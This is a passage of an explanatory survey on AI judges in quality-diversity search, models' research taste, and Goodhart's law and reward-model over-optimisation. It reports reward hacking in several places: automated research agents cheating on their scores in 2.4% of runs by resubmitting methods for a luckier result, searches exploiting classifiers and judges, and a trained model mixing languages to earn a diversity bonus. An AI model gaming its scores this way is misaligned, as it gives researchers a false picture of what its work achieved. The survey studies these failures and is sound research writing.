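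Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, traced one visitor's picture of a car back through its published ancestors, which included a face, an eye and a frog. A scorer that rewarded resemblance to a car would probably have discarded the face. Earle and colleagues note that earlier researchers had tried and failed to evolve known Picbreeder images by rewarding similarity to the target. Adding quality-diversity exploration helped. This is good evidence that deceptive objectives occur outside mazes.

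Earle and colleagues then rebuilt the site with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the visitors. In each session, the model chose parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, then published one picture. Each run had 2,000 sessions. In one version, the model received one of 1,000 written personalities at the start of each session. Higher is better on every measure below.

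| Who chose | Match to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

On both measures of variety, the ordinary model did hardly better than chance. It kept returning to the same few pictures, and its collections often contained dozens of small variations on one shape. Giving the model personalities helped, but not always. In a run with only ten personalities, the model published many near-identical reddish squares because one personality had it look for the colour of terracotta clay.

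With 1,000 personalities, the model scored higher than people on variety of captions, but the difference is well within the margin of error. A more serious problem is that between 10% and 20% of that collection were noisy, uninterpretable patterns, and the same model both chose the pictures and wrote the captions. Earle and colleagues suspect that the patterns act like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that aren't there. If so, some of the measured variety exists only in the captions.

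### Learning which differences matter

Picbreeder's visitors never had to say what made two pictures different. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, tried to learn descriptors from a simpler kind of judgement. They show a rater three candidates and ask which of the second and third is more similar to the first. A program then places all the candidates on a map with a few dimensions. If the rater says the second is more similar, the program adjusts the map to reduce

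$$\max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\big),$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three positions, $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the third candidate is farther from the first than the second is, by at least $m$. The dimensions of the finished map serve as descriptors for MAP-Elites. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed a similar method in the same month.

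Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm, where the true descriptors were the coordinates of the arm's tip. They simulated the rater's judgments by comparing those coordinates. A search with the true descriptors got a QD score of 74.8 out of 100, and one with learned descriptors got 56.4. When the program learned the descriptors only once, from random early candidates, the score fell to 31.8. The differences that matter among good candidates may not be visible among bad ones, so a magazine that learned its descriptors from a first batch of dull poems would probably need to ask its readers again.

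They also applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the search, a model trained on people's similarity judgements replaced live raters. In a blind comparison, 58.4% of the people asked preferred the varied set, and 31.9% preferred the top-scoring images from the same number of ordinary images. For a prompt about a bear in a national park, the learned dimensions seemed to correspond to the bear's size and the type of landscape.

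Nobody had to name those dimensions, which is convenient but makes them harder to challenge. An editor can object that a grid has no row for city poems, but to find a similar gap in a learned map, the editor would first have to work out what each direction means. Raters also report what looks similar to them, not which differences they want to keep.

### Asking a language model

A language model can sort and score candidates from a plain-language description. In the 2023 paper *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 fill a grid of 25 kinds of poem, combining five forms (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) with five tones. GPT-4 wrote each poem, assigned it to a cell, and rated it from 1 to 10. After 200 poems, this method, MAP-Elites, had an average quality-diversity (QD) score of 130 out of 250. Repeatedly rewriting a single starting poem scored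 99, and simply asking for 200 poems scored 76.

However, the search left some cells empty, including some for limericks. A selector can only keep a limerick if the generator writes one. Bradley and colleagues then told GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite. This worked about as well as requesting new poems of randomly chosen kinds, without evolution. For poems, then, much of the benefit seems to have come from telling GPT-4 which kind to write.

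A search can also neglect differences that nobody names as descriptors. In a test with stories about a spy and a politician, one descriptor was which of the two was the hero. Many of the stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the characters dealt with each other, which a writer would care about.

*OMNI* (2023) asks a language model to judge which tasks are interesting enough for a learning agent to attempt next. An agent could spend forever on tasks that are new and learnable but pointless. Nobody has a formula for "interesting", so *OMNI* relies on the sense of it that a model has absorbed from people's writing. In its follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly different. No person has to list descriptors, but the model's training determines which differences count.

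These experiments used older models, and later results have been mixed. In 2025, Inch and colleagues tried the grid method on images, using two small models as judges and descriptors such as detail and style. The judges put similar images in very different cells and gave inconsistent ratings. Choosing suitable descriptors was also a burden on the user. Stronger judges might well sort images better, but the user would still have to choose the descriptors. Inch and colleagues returned to novelty search, measuring the distance between images with a standard image-recognition model. Their method produced the equivalent of 3.6 distinct images per set, against 1.8 for the grid. About one image in a hundred drifted from the request, and they didn't measure how good the images looked.

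*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) avoids hand-made descriptors by comparing neighbouring recommendations. The system recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies to buy or books to read, and writes a reason for each. A new recommendation stays if a language model classifies it as different from the closest ones in the archive. Otherwise, it has to beat its nearest neighbour in a blind comparison. The full system also learns which items look promising and builds on earlier reasons. The simplest version picks items at random and writes each reason from scratch.

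When a language model scored recommendations of companies for Disney to acquire, the full system averaged 2.91 out of 10 and the simplest version 2.40. There was no such gain when the score was a real reader's star rating of a children's book. For two readers, the full system averaged 4.15 and 4.12 out of 5, and the simplest version 4.17 and 4.19, though the full system kept more books. The gains elsewhere might partly reflect the judge's taste, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because readers had rated only the book, so a better reason for recommending it couldn't raise the score.

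### Does variety protect against a bad judge?

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis write that a diverse set of solutions is valuable for escaping imperfect objectives. This should work in the poem grid if the scorer overrates melancholy poems. The mistake is harmless there because melancholy poems compete only with one another. But if the scorer overrates any poem that ends with the word "silence", such poems could win all nine cells, because poems of every mood and form can end that way.

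Some evidence suggests that variety helps. Ding and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts that combined two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". The red often spread to the car, and the automatic scorer didn't reliably catch it. When people compared the varied sets with the top scorers, 52.8% judged the varied set more accurate and 40.6% chose the top scorers. Bradley and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories and opinion pieces. Texts from a search that pursued only the model's score got an average quality rating of 3.5 from people, and texts from the quality-diversity search got 3.9. But texts written without any search got 4.1, so variety may only have reduced the loss in quality that searching caused. The raters were the researchers and their colleagues, though they didn't know which method had produced each text.

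The clearest evidence against the claim comes from an older paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran MAP-Elites with 1,000 cells, one for each category an image classifier had learned, such as "starfish" or "baseball". The score was the classifier's confidence that a picture belonged to the category. After 5,000 generations the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for real photographs, yet people could not recognise most of the pictures, and the "baseball" was red stitching on a white background.

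Picbreeder's visitors had bred recognisable pictures from the same kind of small network, which shows that the generator could produce them, but the judge didn't require them. The 1,000 winners were also strikingly varied, so at a glance the whole grid might have looked like the result of a successful search. Nguyen and colleagues got the same result when they evolved pictures for one category at a time. Keeping many winners therefore didn't cause the problem or prevent it.

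Protection was unlikely in this experiment because the same classifier both defined the cells and scored the pictures. GPT-4 did both for Bradley and colleagues' poem grid, which therefore had the same weakness. Bradley and colleagues suspected that their searches had also exploited the judge. In the story and opinion tests, where another model gave scores between 0 and 1, its ratings mostly agreed with people's, but the agreement weakened above 0.995.

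Errors can also spread between cells. In one run, Nguyen and colleagues' search used similar pictures to fool the classifier about three kinds of lizard. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) argues that the winners in different cells are likely to have much in common, even when they behave very differently. A search can therefore use a good feature from one cell to improve another, but "silence" can also spread from the melancholy haiku to the funny sonnet. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger in an archive of mathematics problems. A flawed problem that keeps serving as a parent can pass on its mistakes, so the method regularly replaces some of the archive with clean problems from the original collection.

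A measure of variety can be exploited too. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a language model to give different answers to the same question, to counter the loss of variety that training often causes. Rewarding difference alone made the answers very diverse, but accuracy collapsed, and in some cases a model earned the reward by mixing languages. The final method gives the diversity bonus only to answers above a quality threshold, and penalises excessive length and switching languages. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. The threshold comes from a reward model, so the bonus is reliable only if that model's scores are.

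An archive is safer when each cell has a reliable check. In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) work on database queries, which a program can check by running them and comparing the results with a known answer. Before training a model, they use MAP-Elites to collect correct queries that take different approaches, and they keep showing the model these examples during training. The trained model retained 62% of its original correct strategies on one test and 60% on another, while the other training methods retained between 30% and 39%. On ambiguous questions, its answers covered both readings 27.0% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative. A language model proposed the approaches that define the cells, but it couldn't put a wrong query in the archive by overrating it. Moussa and colleagues still had to decide which of two correct queries in a cell should win, and they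 chose the shorter one.

The magazine has no such check for poems. It could use several judges, as Bradley and colleagues suggest, in the hope that they make different mistakes. But some of Nguyen and colleagues' pictures fooled a second network as thoroughly as the first, even when the two had different designs. They also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits to reject the fooling images, but the search kept finding new ones through many rounds of retraining. The editor may be better able to catch the problem, because nine poems of different moods and forms that all end in "silence" look suspicious side by side, while a single winner might just seem good.

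## Can models learn which research ideas are worth pursuing?

Language models now write research proposals as easily as poems, so scientists also face more candidates than they can try. *Research taste* is the ability to choose well among them. A poor choice can do more harm in research than in poetry, because a laboratory may lose a year on a weak idea, while a magazine that prints a weak poem can print a better one the next week. Research taste is also easier to study than taste in poetry, because there are records of what researchers thought of one another's work, such as citations and peer reviews.

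*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) splits research taste into strategic taste, which means choosing a problem that matters, and tactical taste, which means designing good experiments on it and interpreting the results. Models do much better on some tests of research taste than on others, and this seems to depend mostly on how each test's right answer is defined.

### Learning from citations

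Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model to predict which of two papers other researchers would cite more. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv through 2024. Each pair had two papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations. Their model, Scientific Judge, sees the titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It is rewarded in training when it picks the more-cited one. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, it doesn't score papers individually.

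For the test, the researchers showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as right only if the model picked the more cited paper both times. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. These are the results for a version with 30 billion parameters:

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
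| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge's training pairs stopped at 2024, so it could not have memorised the answers for 2025 papers from them. Training also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science papers improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor, so the judge wasn't just recognising work from famous laboratories.

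GPT-5.4, a large general model, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. That is one point below the trained model, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs. Some of the gains in smaller models also came from learning to ignore the order of the papers in each pair. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its starting score was far below chance, which suggests that it usually chose by position before training.

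Tong and colleagues compare citations to Hume's joint verdict of qualified critics, but anyone who publishes can cite a paper, and for many reasons. In one example, the judge correctly picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because it predicted that interest in algorithms would last longer. That is a sensible forecast of what researchers will use, but a study of a rare disease could matter a great deal to a few thousand patients and still attract few citations.

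### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a generator, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a recent paper and proposes a follow-up study. For each paper it writes a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. The reward for idea $i$ is its share of wins:

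$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(i,j),$$

where $s(i,j)$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of five, an idea that beats three of its four rivals gets 0.75. As in rubric training, ideas with above-average rewards become more likely. The average reward in a group is always 0.5, so the tournament, like other comparisons, can't reveal that every idea in the group is poor.

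After training, the larger of the two thinker models proposed ideas that beat its untrained version's on 81.5% of test papers from the same months as its training papers, and on 83.0% of later papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided the winners by majority vote. No human researchers rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

The researchers also trained a thinker with a judge that had not been trained on citations. This thinker's ideas beat the untrained version's on 73.0% of the earlier papers and 70.5% of the later ones, so well over half of the improvement beyond an even split didn't depend on learning from citations. The ideas may have improved, or the thinker may have learned what language models rate highly. Training against a learned judge can also reward ideas that the judge mistakenly rates highly, as the next section explains.

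### Agreeing with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experts' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

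Before the discussions, when one expert preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared the preference only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, though that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Agreement was only 59% among confident judgments before discussion and 49% among all judgments after it.

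Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to work out why the experts disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work. In 23%, the experts had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Only these last disagreements were clearly about values. Much of research taste seems to be forecasting, and forecasts, unlike a preference for funny poems, can turn out to be wrong.

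The final test used only pairs in which a confident expert's scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other experts agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to the 50% expected from chance. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's advantage over chance is uncertain.

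Baig and colleagues point out that two of the models near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. There are too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but these results suggest that getting better at other work doesn't automatically improve a model's judgement of safety proposals.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. The rubric instructed both experts and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but models often did, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by an average of 17 points on those 18 pairs.

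Models may also have been at a disadvantage because Claude Opus 4.6 had already filtered Baig and colleagues' proposals through several rounds of best-of-N selection. If this removed the proposals with faults that language models can recognise, those left would differ mostly in ways that models can't detect. A model might do better on an unfiltered pool.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the experts had talked to one another while the models had worked alone. One of the *TASTE* researchers conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Researchers choosing a year's work would presumably take longer, and might judge the proposals differently.

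### Choosing a project's next step

Most papers end with suggestions for future work, which researchers can also use to test models' judgement. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) made 80 pairs of suggestions from 19 recent machine learning papers. A model reads about a project's goal and results, then chooses between a direction the project's researchers recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. For example, one project had trained AI agents to search biomedical papers. Its researchers recommended giving the agents tools for following citations, and the alternative was to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

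The eight models chose the researchers' own direction in both orders for 45.0% to 67.5% of the pairs (chance would give 25%), and the alternative in both orders for 15.0% to 36.2%. The models often disagreed with the researchers on the same pairs, and at least four models rejected the researchers' direction on 24 of the 80 pairs. Most of these disagreements persisted when Trehan and Chopra changed the instructions, even when they asked the models to predict what the researchers would do.

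Models seem to share some preferences of their own. Among the disagreements, they often chose testing an idea at larger scale or in more settings over a new method or an application. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available, so this is only a hint of a preference.

People also disagreed with the papers' researchers. In a small pilot with ten participants, 61.1% of choices matched the researchers' recommendation. Participants saw each pair in only one order, so that figure isn't comparable with the models' scores. If we count a choice that changes with the order as half right, the best model scores about 75%, but it judged all 80 pairs and the participants judged only 23. This is some evidence that the models' disagreements are no more unusual than disagreements among people.

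The test also doesn't treat the researchers' choice as correct, since they may have listed a direction because they had funding for it or already knew how to do it. A crude rule that picks whichever option is worded more like the project description would match their choice in 80% of pairs, more often than any of the models did, even though it doesn't judge the quality of the ideas.

### Can more proposals make up for weak judgement?

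Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, provide evidence on whether models that can't reliably pick good ideas could instead generate so many that some are sure to be good. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared those with the papers that researchers published between January and August 2026.

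They measured how well the ideas matched by finding the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper. A language model then checked whether any of the five shared the paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, with rarer matches counting for more. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another. The agents reached only 18% of that level for ideas, and 26% on a similar measure of which earlier papers they cited.

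Each of these groups had only 300 proposals, while the largest area had 5,188 papers, so the agents might have written too few. To test this, Zhong and colleagues expanded some groups until they had as many proposals as the area had papers, making them 3.8 to 17 times larger. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human score.

The agents found the right problems much more often than the right approaches. For example, some large language models contain many specialised parts called experts, which take time to load from memory. One paper retrained the component that chooses among the experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent that identified the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts to load early. The researchers noticed this pattern in a second case, where the agent added machinery around a network that the human paper had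 modified.

Proposals that match no paper look, on average, like weaker ideas rather than good ones that everyone else missed. Zhong and colleagues asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. The proposals that matched no paper averaged 47.

That comparison is a little unfair to the agents. The papers described ideas that people had already tried and found worth publishing, while nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, and their suspicions may have affected their ratings. Most of the models were smaller or cheaper, so stronger models might do better. A low average among 48 unmatched proposals also doesn't rule out one excellent idea in a thousand, which is what someone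 generating thousands would hope to find.

They would still need a judge who could recognise it. In the bell-curve model from the poem example, a judge whose scores have correlation $\rho$ with true value picks the better of two random candidates with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The correlation between a judge's scores and the proposals' true value would be about 0.31 for a judge that is right 60% of the time, like Fable 5 on TASTE, and about 0.75 for one that is right 77% of the time, like the experts. The 60% judge's favourite among 1,000 proposals would then have about the same expected value as the 77% judge's favourite among seven, so a fairly small improvement in judgement can replace a large number of extra proposals. This calculation treats the experts' preferences as true value, and both judges would probably do worse on a real pool, because the TASTE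 pairs had unusually clear differences.

Generating more candidates therefore helps only up to a point, for two reasons. A weak judge wastes most of the benefit of a large pool, and no judge can choose an approach that the generator never proposes. A better judge would help with only the first problem.

### Three different targets

These tests seem to disagree about whether models have research taste, but each one counts something different as a good choice.

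| Test | What counts as right | Models | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | The paper with more citations | 82.7% (trained judge) | 25% | not tested |
| Baig and colleagues | The proposal an expert scored higher | 60% (best) | 50% | 77% |
| Trehan and Chopra | The direction a project's researchers recommended | 67.5% (best) | 25% | 61.1%, in one order only |
| Zhong and colleagues | Ideas like those a field published next | 18% of the human level (average) | not given | 100% by definition |

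Citations are probably the easiest of these to predict. They combine many people's decisions, which evens out individual quirks, and there are enough of them to provide hundreds of thousands of training examples. For every paper in the pairs, researchers had also judged the idea worth pursuing and the result worth posting. Scientific Judge has therefore learned to compare finished work. Its training data included few of the ideas that researchers abandoned, which a selector for new proposals needs to recognise.

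Matching expert judgment is harder, partly because experts don't always agree with each other. The ten researchers from two organisations who set the standard for TASTE reached clear agreement only when they were confident and had talked to each other. Matching what a field does next is harder still, because it requires generating an idea as well as recognising a good one.

Choosing a model by its score on one target can mean choosing the worst model on another. In Zhong and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout matched the 2026 papers' ideas more often than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution.

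All of these standards also favour what researchers already value. If a whole field neglects an important problem, a proposal to work on it may attract few citations, puzzle the experts and match nothing that anyone publishes. Testing the idea would give better evidence and can overturn opinions about it. Zhong and colleagues mention work by Si and others in which expert raters initially favoured language models' ideas, but that advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out.

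### When experiments can decide

Models do much better when an experiment can quickly show whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from several benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results before trying again.

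Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per fault. The best method improved results on all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%.

The human figure comes from ideas by 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method but couldn't test and revise it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The comparison doesn't show that the agents' first ideas were better, and the agents needed six hours of testing on average to beat the best human ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. When a reliable score is available after every attempt, a good first choice seems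 to matter much less, and making more attempts can replace some judgement.

Volume isn't the whole explanation, though. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts under the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. Both could only design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Models can therefore have good tactical taste, at least on these tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn say they designed to be easy to check and to give quick feedback.

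In both studies, people had already made the strategic choices. Chen and colleagues decided which ten faults mattered and which benchmarks would represent them, and they propose that people continue to make these decisions. Their agents cheated on the scoring in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method because random variation might give it a higher score. The researchers excluded those runs.

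Many questions in alignment have no such benchmark. Nobody can yet directly measure whether a future system would behave well in a situation that has never arisen. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. An agent's errors can go uncorrected because the people checking its work share them or fail to notice them.

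Even when researchers find a number to optimise, it may not measure what they wanted to know. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents raised scores but often missed the point of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

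## Why can choosing the highest score make results worse?

If a judge's mistakes are purely random, some candidates are wasted, but the winner of a larger pool is still a better poem on average. Real judges also make systematic mistakes, and a large enough pool will contain poems that score high because of them. Generating more poems can then give the magazine worse results.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control. The version people usually quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

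*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the law. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Similarly, the winner of best-of-N is usually worse than its score suggests, though still better than a random poem.

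*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous. The measure tracks the goal among typical candidates, but the selector picks candidates so unusual that the relationship no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

The other two variants matter less here. In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal share a cause, so selecting on the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, informative answers may be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone or something deliberately manipulates the measure.

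### One flaw in a thousand

Suppose the magazine's judge ranks poems exactly by true value, except that it gives top marks to any poem in which the first letters of the lines spell WINTER. The generator writes one of these acrostics in every 1,000 attempts, and they are average poems, with an expected true value of 0.

If the pool contains no acrostics, the magazine gets the best of N ordinary poems. If it contains any, an acrostic wins. The chance of having none is $0.999^N$, so

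$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true value of winner}] = 0.999^N \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } N \text{ normal draws}].$$

| Poems (N) | Chance of no acrostic | Best ordinary poem | Expected true value of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 0.0002 |

Generating more poems helps at first, because better ones turn up while acrostics are still unlikely. The expected value peaks at about 2.28 with roughly 130 poems. With 10,000, the magazine almost always prints an acrostic and does about as well as it would by picking a poem at random. The average proxy score keeps rising, so someone who watches only the scores will think the poems are improving.

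Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because this judge picks the better of two random poems about 99.9% of the time. The earlier judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 with true value, does so only 70% of the time. Yet when each judge chooses from 1,000 poems, the earlier judge's winner has an expected value of 1.94, compared with 1.19 for this judge's winner. We can't say which judge is better without knowing how many poems it will choose from.

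*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why such flaws are easy to miss. At N = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of scores, but most tests of reward models average over the whole range. The paper proves that a flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until N approaches $1/\delta$, which is 1,000 for the acrostics. A magazine that relies on its selector to express its values therefore depends on how the selector treats a few very unusual poems.

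### Measuring over-optimisation

People had often noticed over-optimisation before 2022, but measuring it with human raters was expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

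The gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how far selection or training has moved the output from the generator's ordinary behaviour. For best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors eat into them. The constants differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

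According to this formula, best-of-N loses all its gains at twice the distance at which quality peaks. Reaching that point takes many more candidates, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, it wouldn't return to its starting level until about 5 million. With the acrostic judge, the gains are gone by 10,000, perhaps because it has one severe flaw while a real reward model has many smaller ones.

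With larger proxies, results peaked higher and declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator started out better, so it gained less from optimisation, but it didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one did.

Training had to move the output much further from the original generator than selection did, whether to improve it or to over-optimise it. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, though training reached a higher peak. These differences are a reason not to treat distance as a universal measure of over-optimisation. The usual penalty for drifting from the original generator had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding may depend on their training settings.

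They left one important question open, which was how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer it with a mathematical model and a larger experiment. In their model, the gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true values, $K$ the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to the prompt. Either the divergence or the data sets the limit, whichever allows less. Once the data is the limit, further selection can't help and may do harm.

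To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the best gain with up to 8,192 candidates closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. If the formula holds, the magazine should increase its pool roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons it has collected, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling on quality by only about 40%. Neither experiment used human raters, so both leave out any difference between what raters mark as better and what people want.

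### The shape depends on the judge

Quality doesn't have to rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible results of selecting harder:

- *Steady gain.* The judge stays reliable all the way to the top.
- *Rise, then fall.* High scores usually indicate good poems, but the highest don't, as with the acrostics.
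- *Immediate decline.* The judge prefers bad poems, so even choosing between two does harm.
- *Decline, then gain.* Fairly high scores go to polished but dull poems, and only the very highest go to excellent ones.

Khalaf and colleagues say that as the number of candidates grows, the winner's expected quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true values are. This seems too strong. Suppose poems between the 45th and 90th percentiles of the judge's ranking are worth 1, as are the top 0.1%, and all others are worth 0. The winner's expected value is 0.45 for a single poem, 0.64 for the best of 3, 0.05 for the best of 50 and 0.99 for the best of 5,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that expected quality can't change direction more often than true value does as we move up the judge's ranking. In this example, both change direction twice.

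They also looked for these shapes in public data on 13 reward models, each tested on five sets of questions with answers that a program can check. In six of the 65 combinations of model and question set, the highest-scoring eighth of candidates was worse than average. All six involved the same set of short programming tasks. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. With three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one candidate.

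Most of the reward models didn't show this failure, but each pool held only 32 responses. A flaw that affects one response in 1,000 would rarely appear in pools that small.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether selection eventually fails can depend on how often the judge makes very large mistakes. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

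*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true value plus an independent error. A poem can get an extraordinary score because it is extraordinary, because the error is large, or both. If true value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from both, and the poem's expected true value is 5. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very heavy tails, a huge error is by far the more likely explanation. The expected true value is then only about 0.2 for a poem scoring 10 and about 0.02 for one scoring 100, so the higher score is weaker evidence of a good poem.

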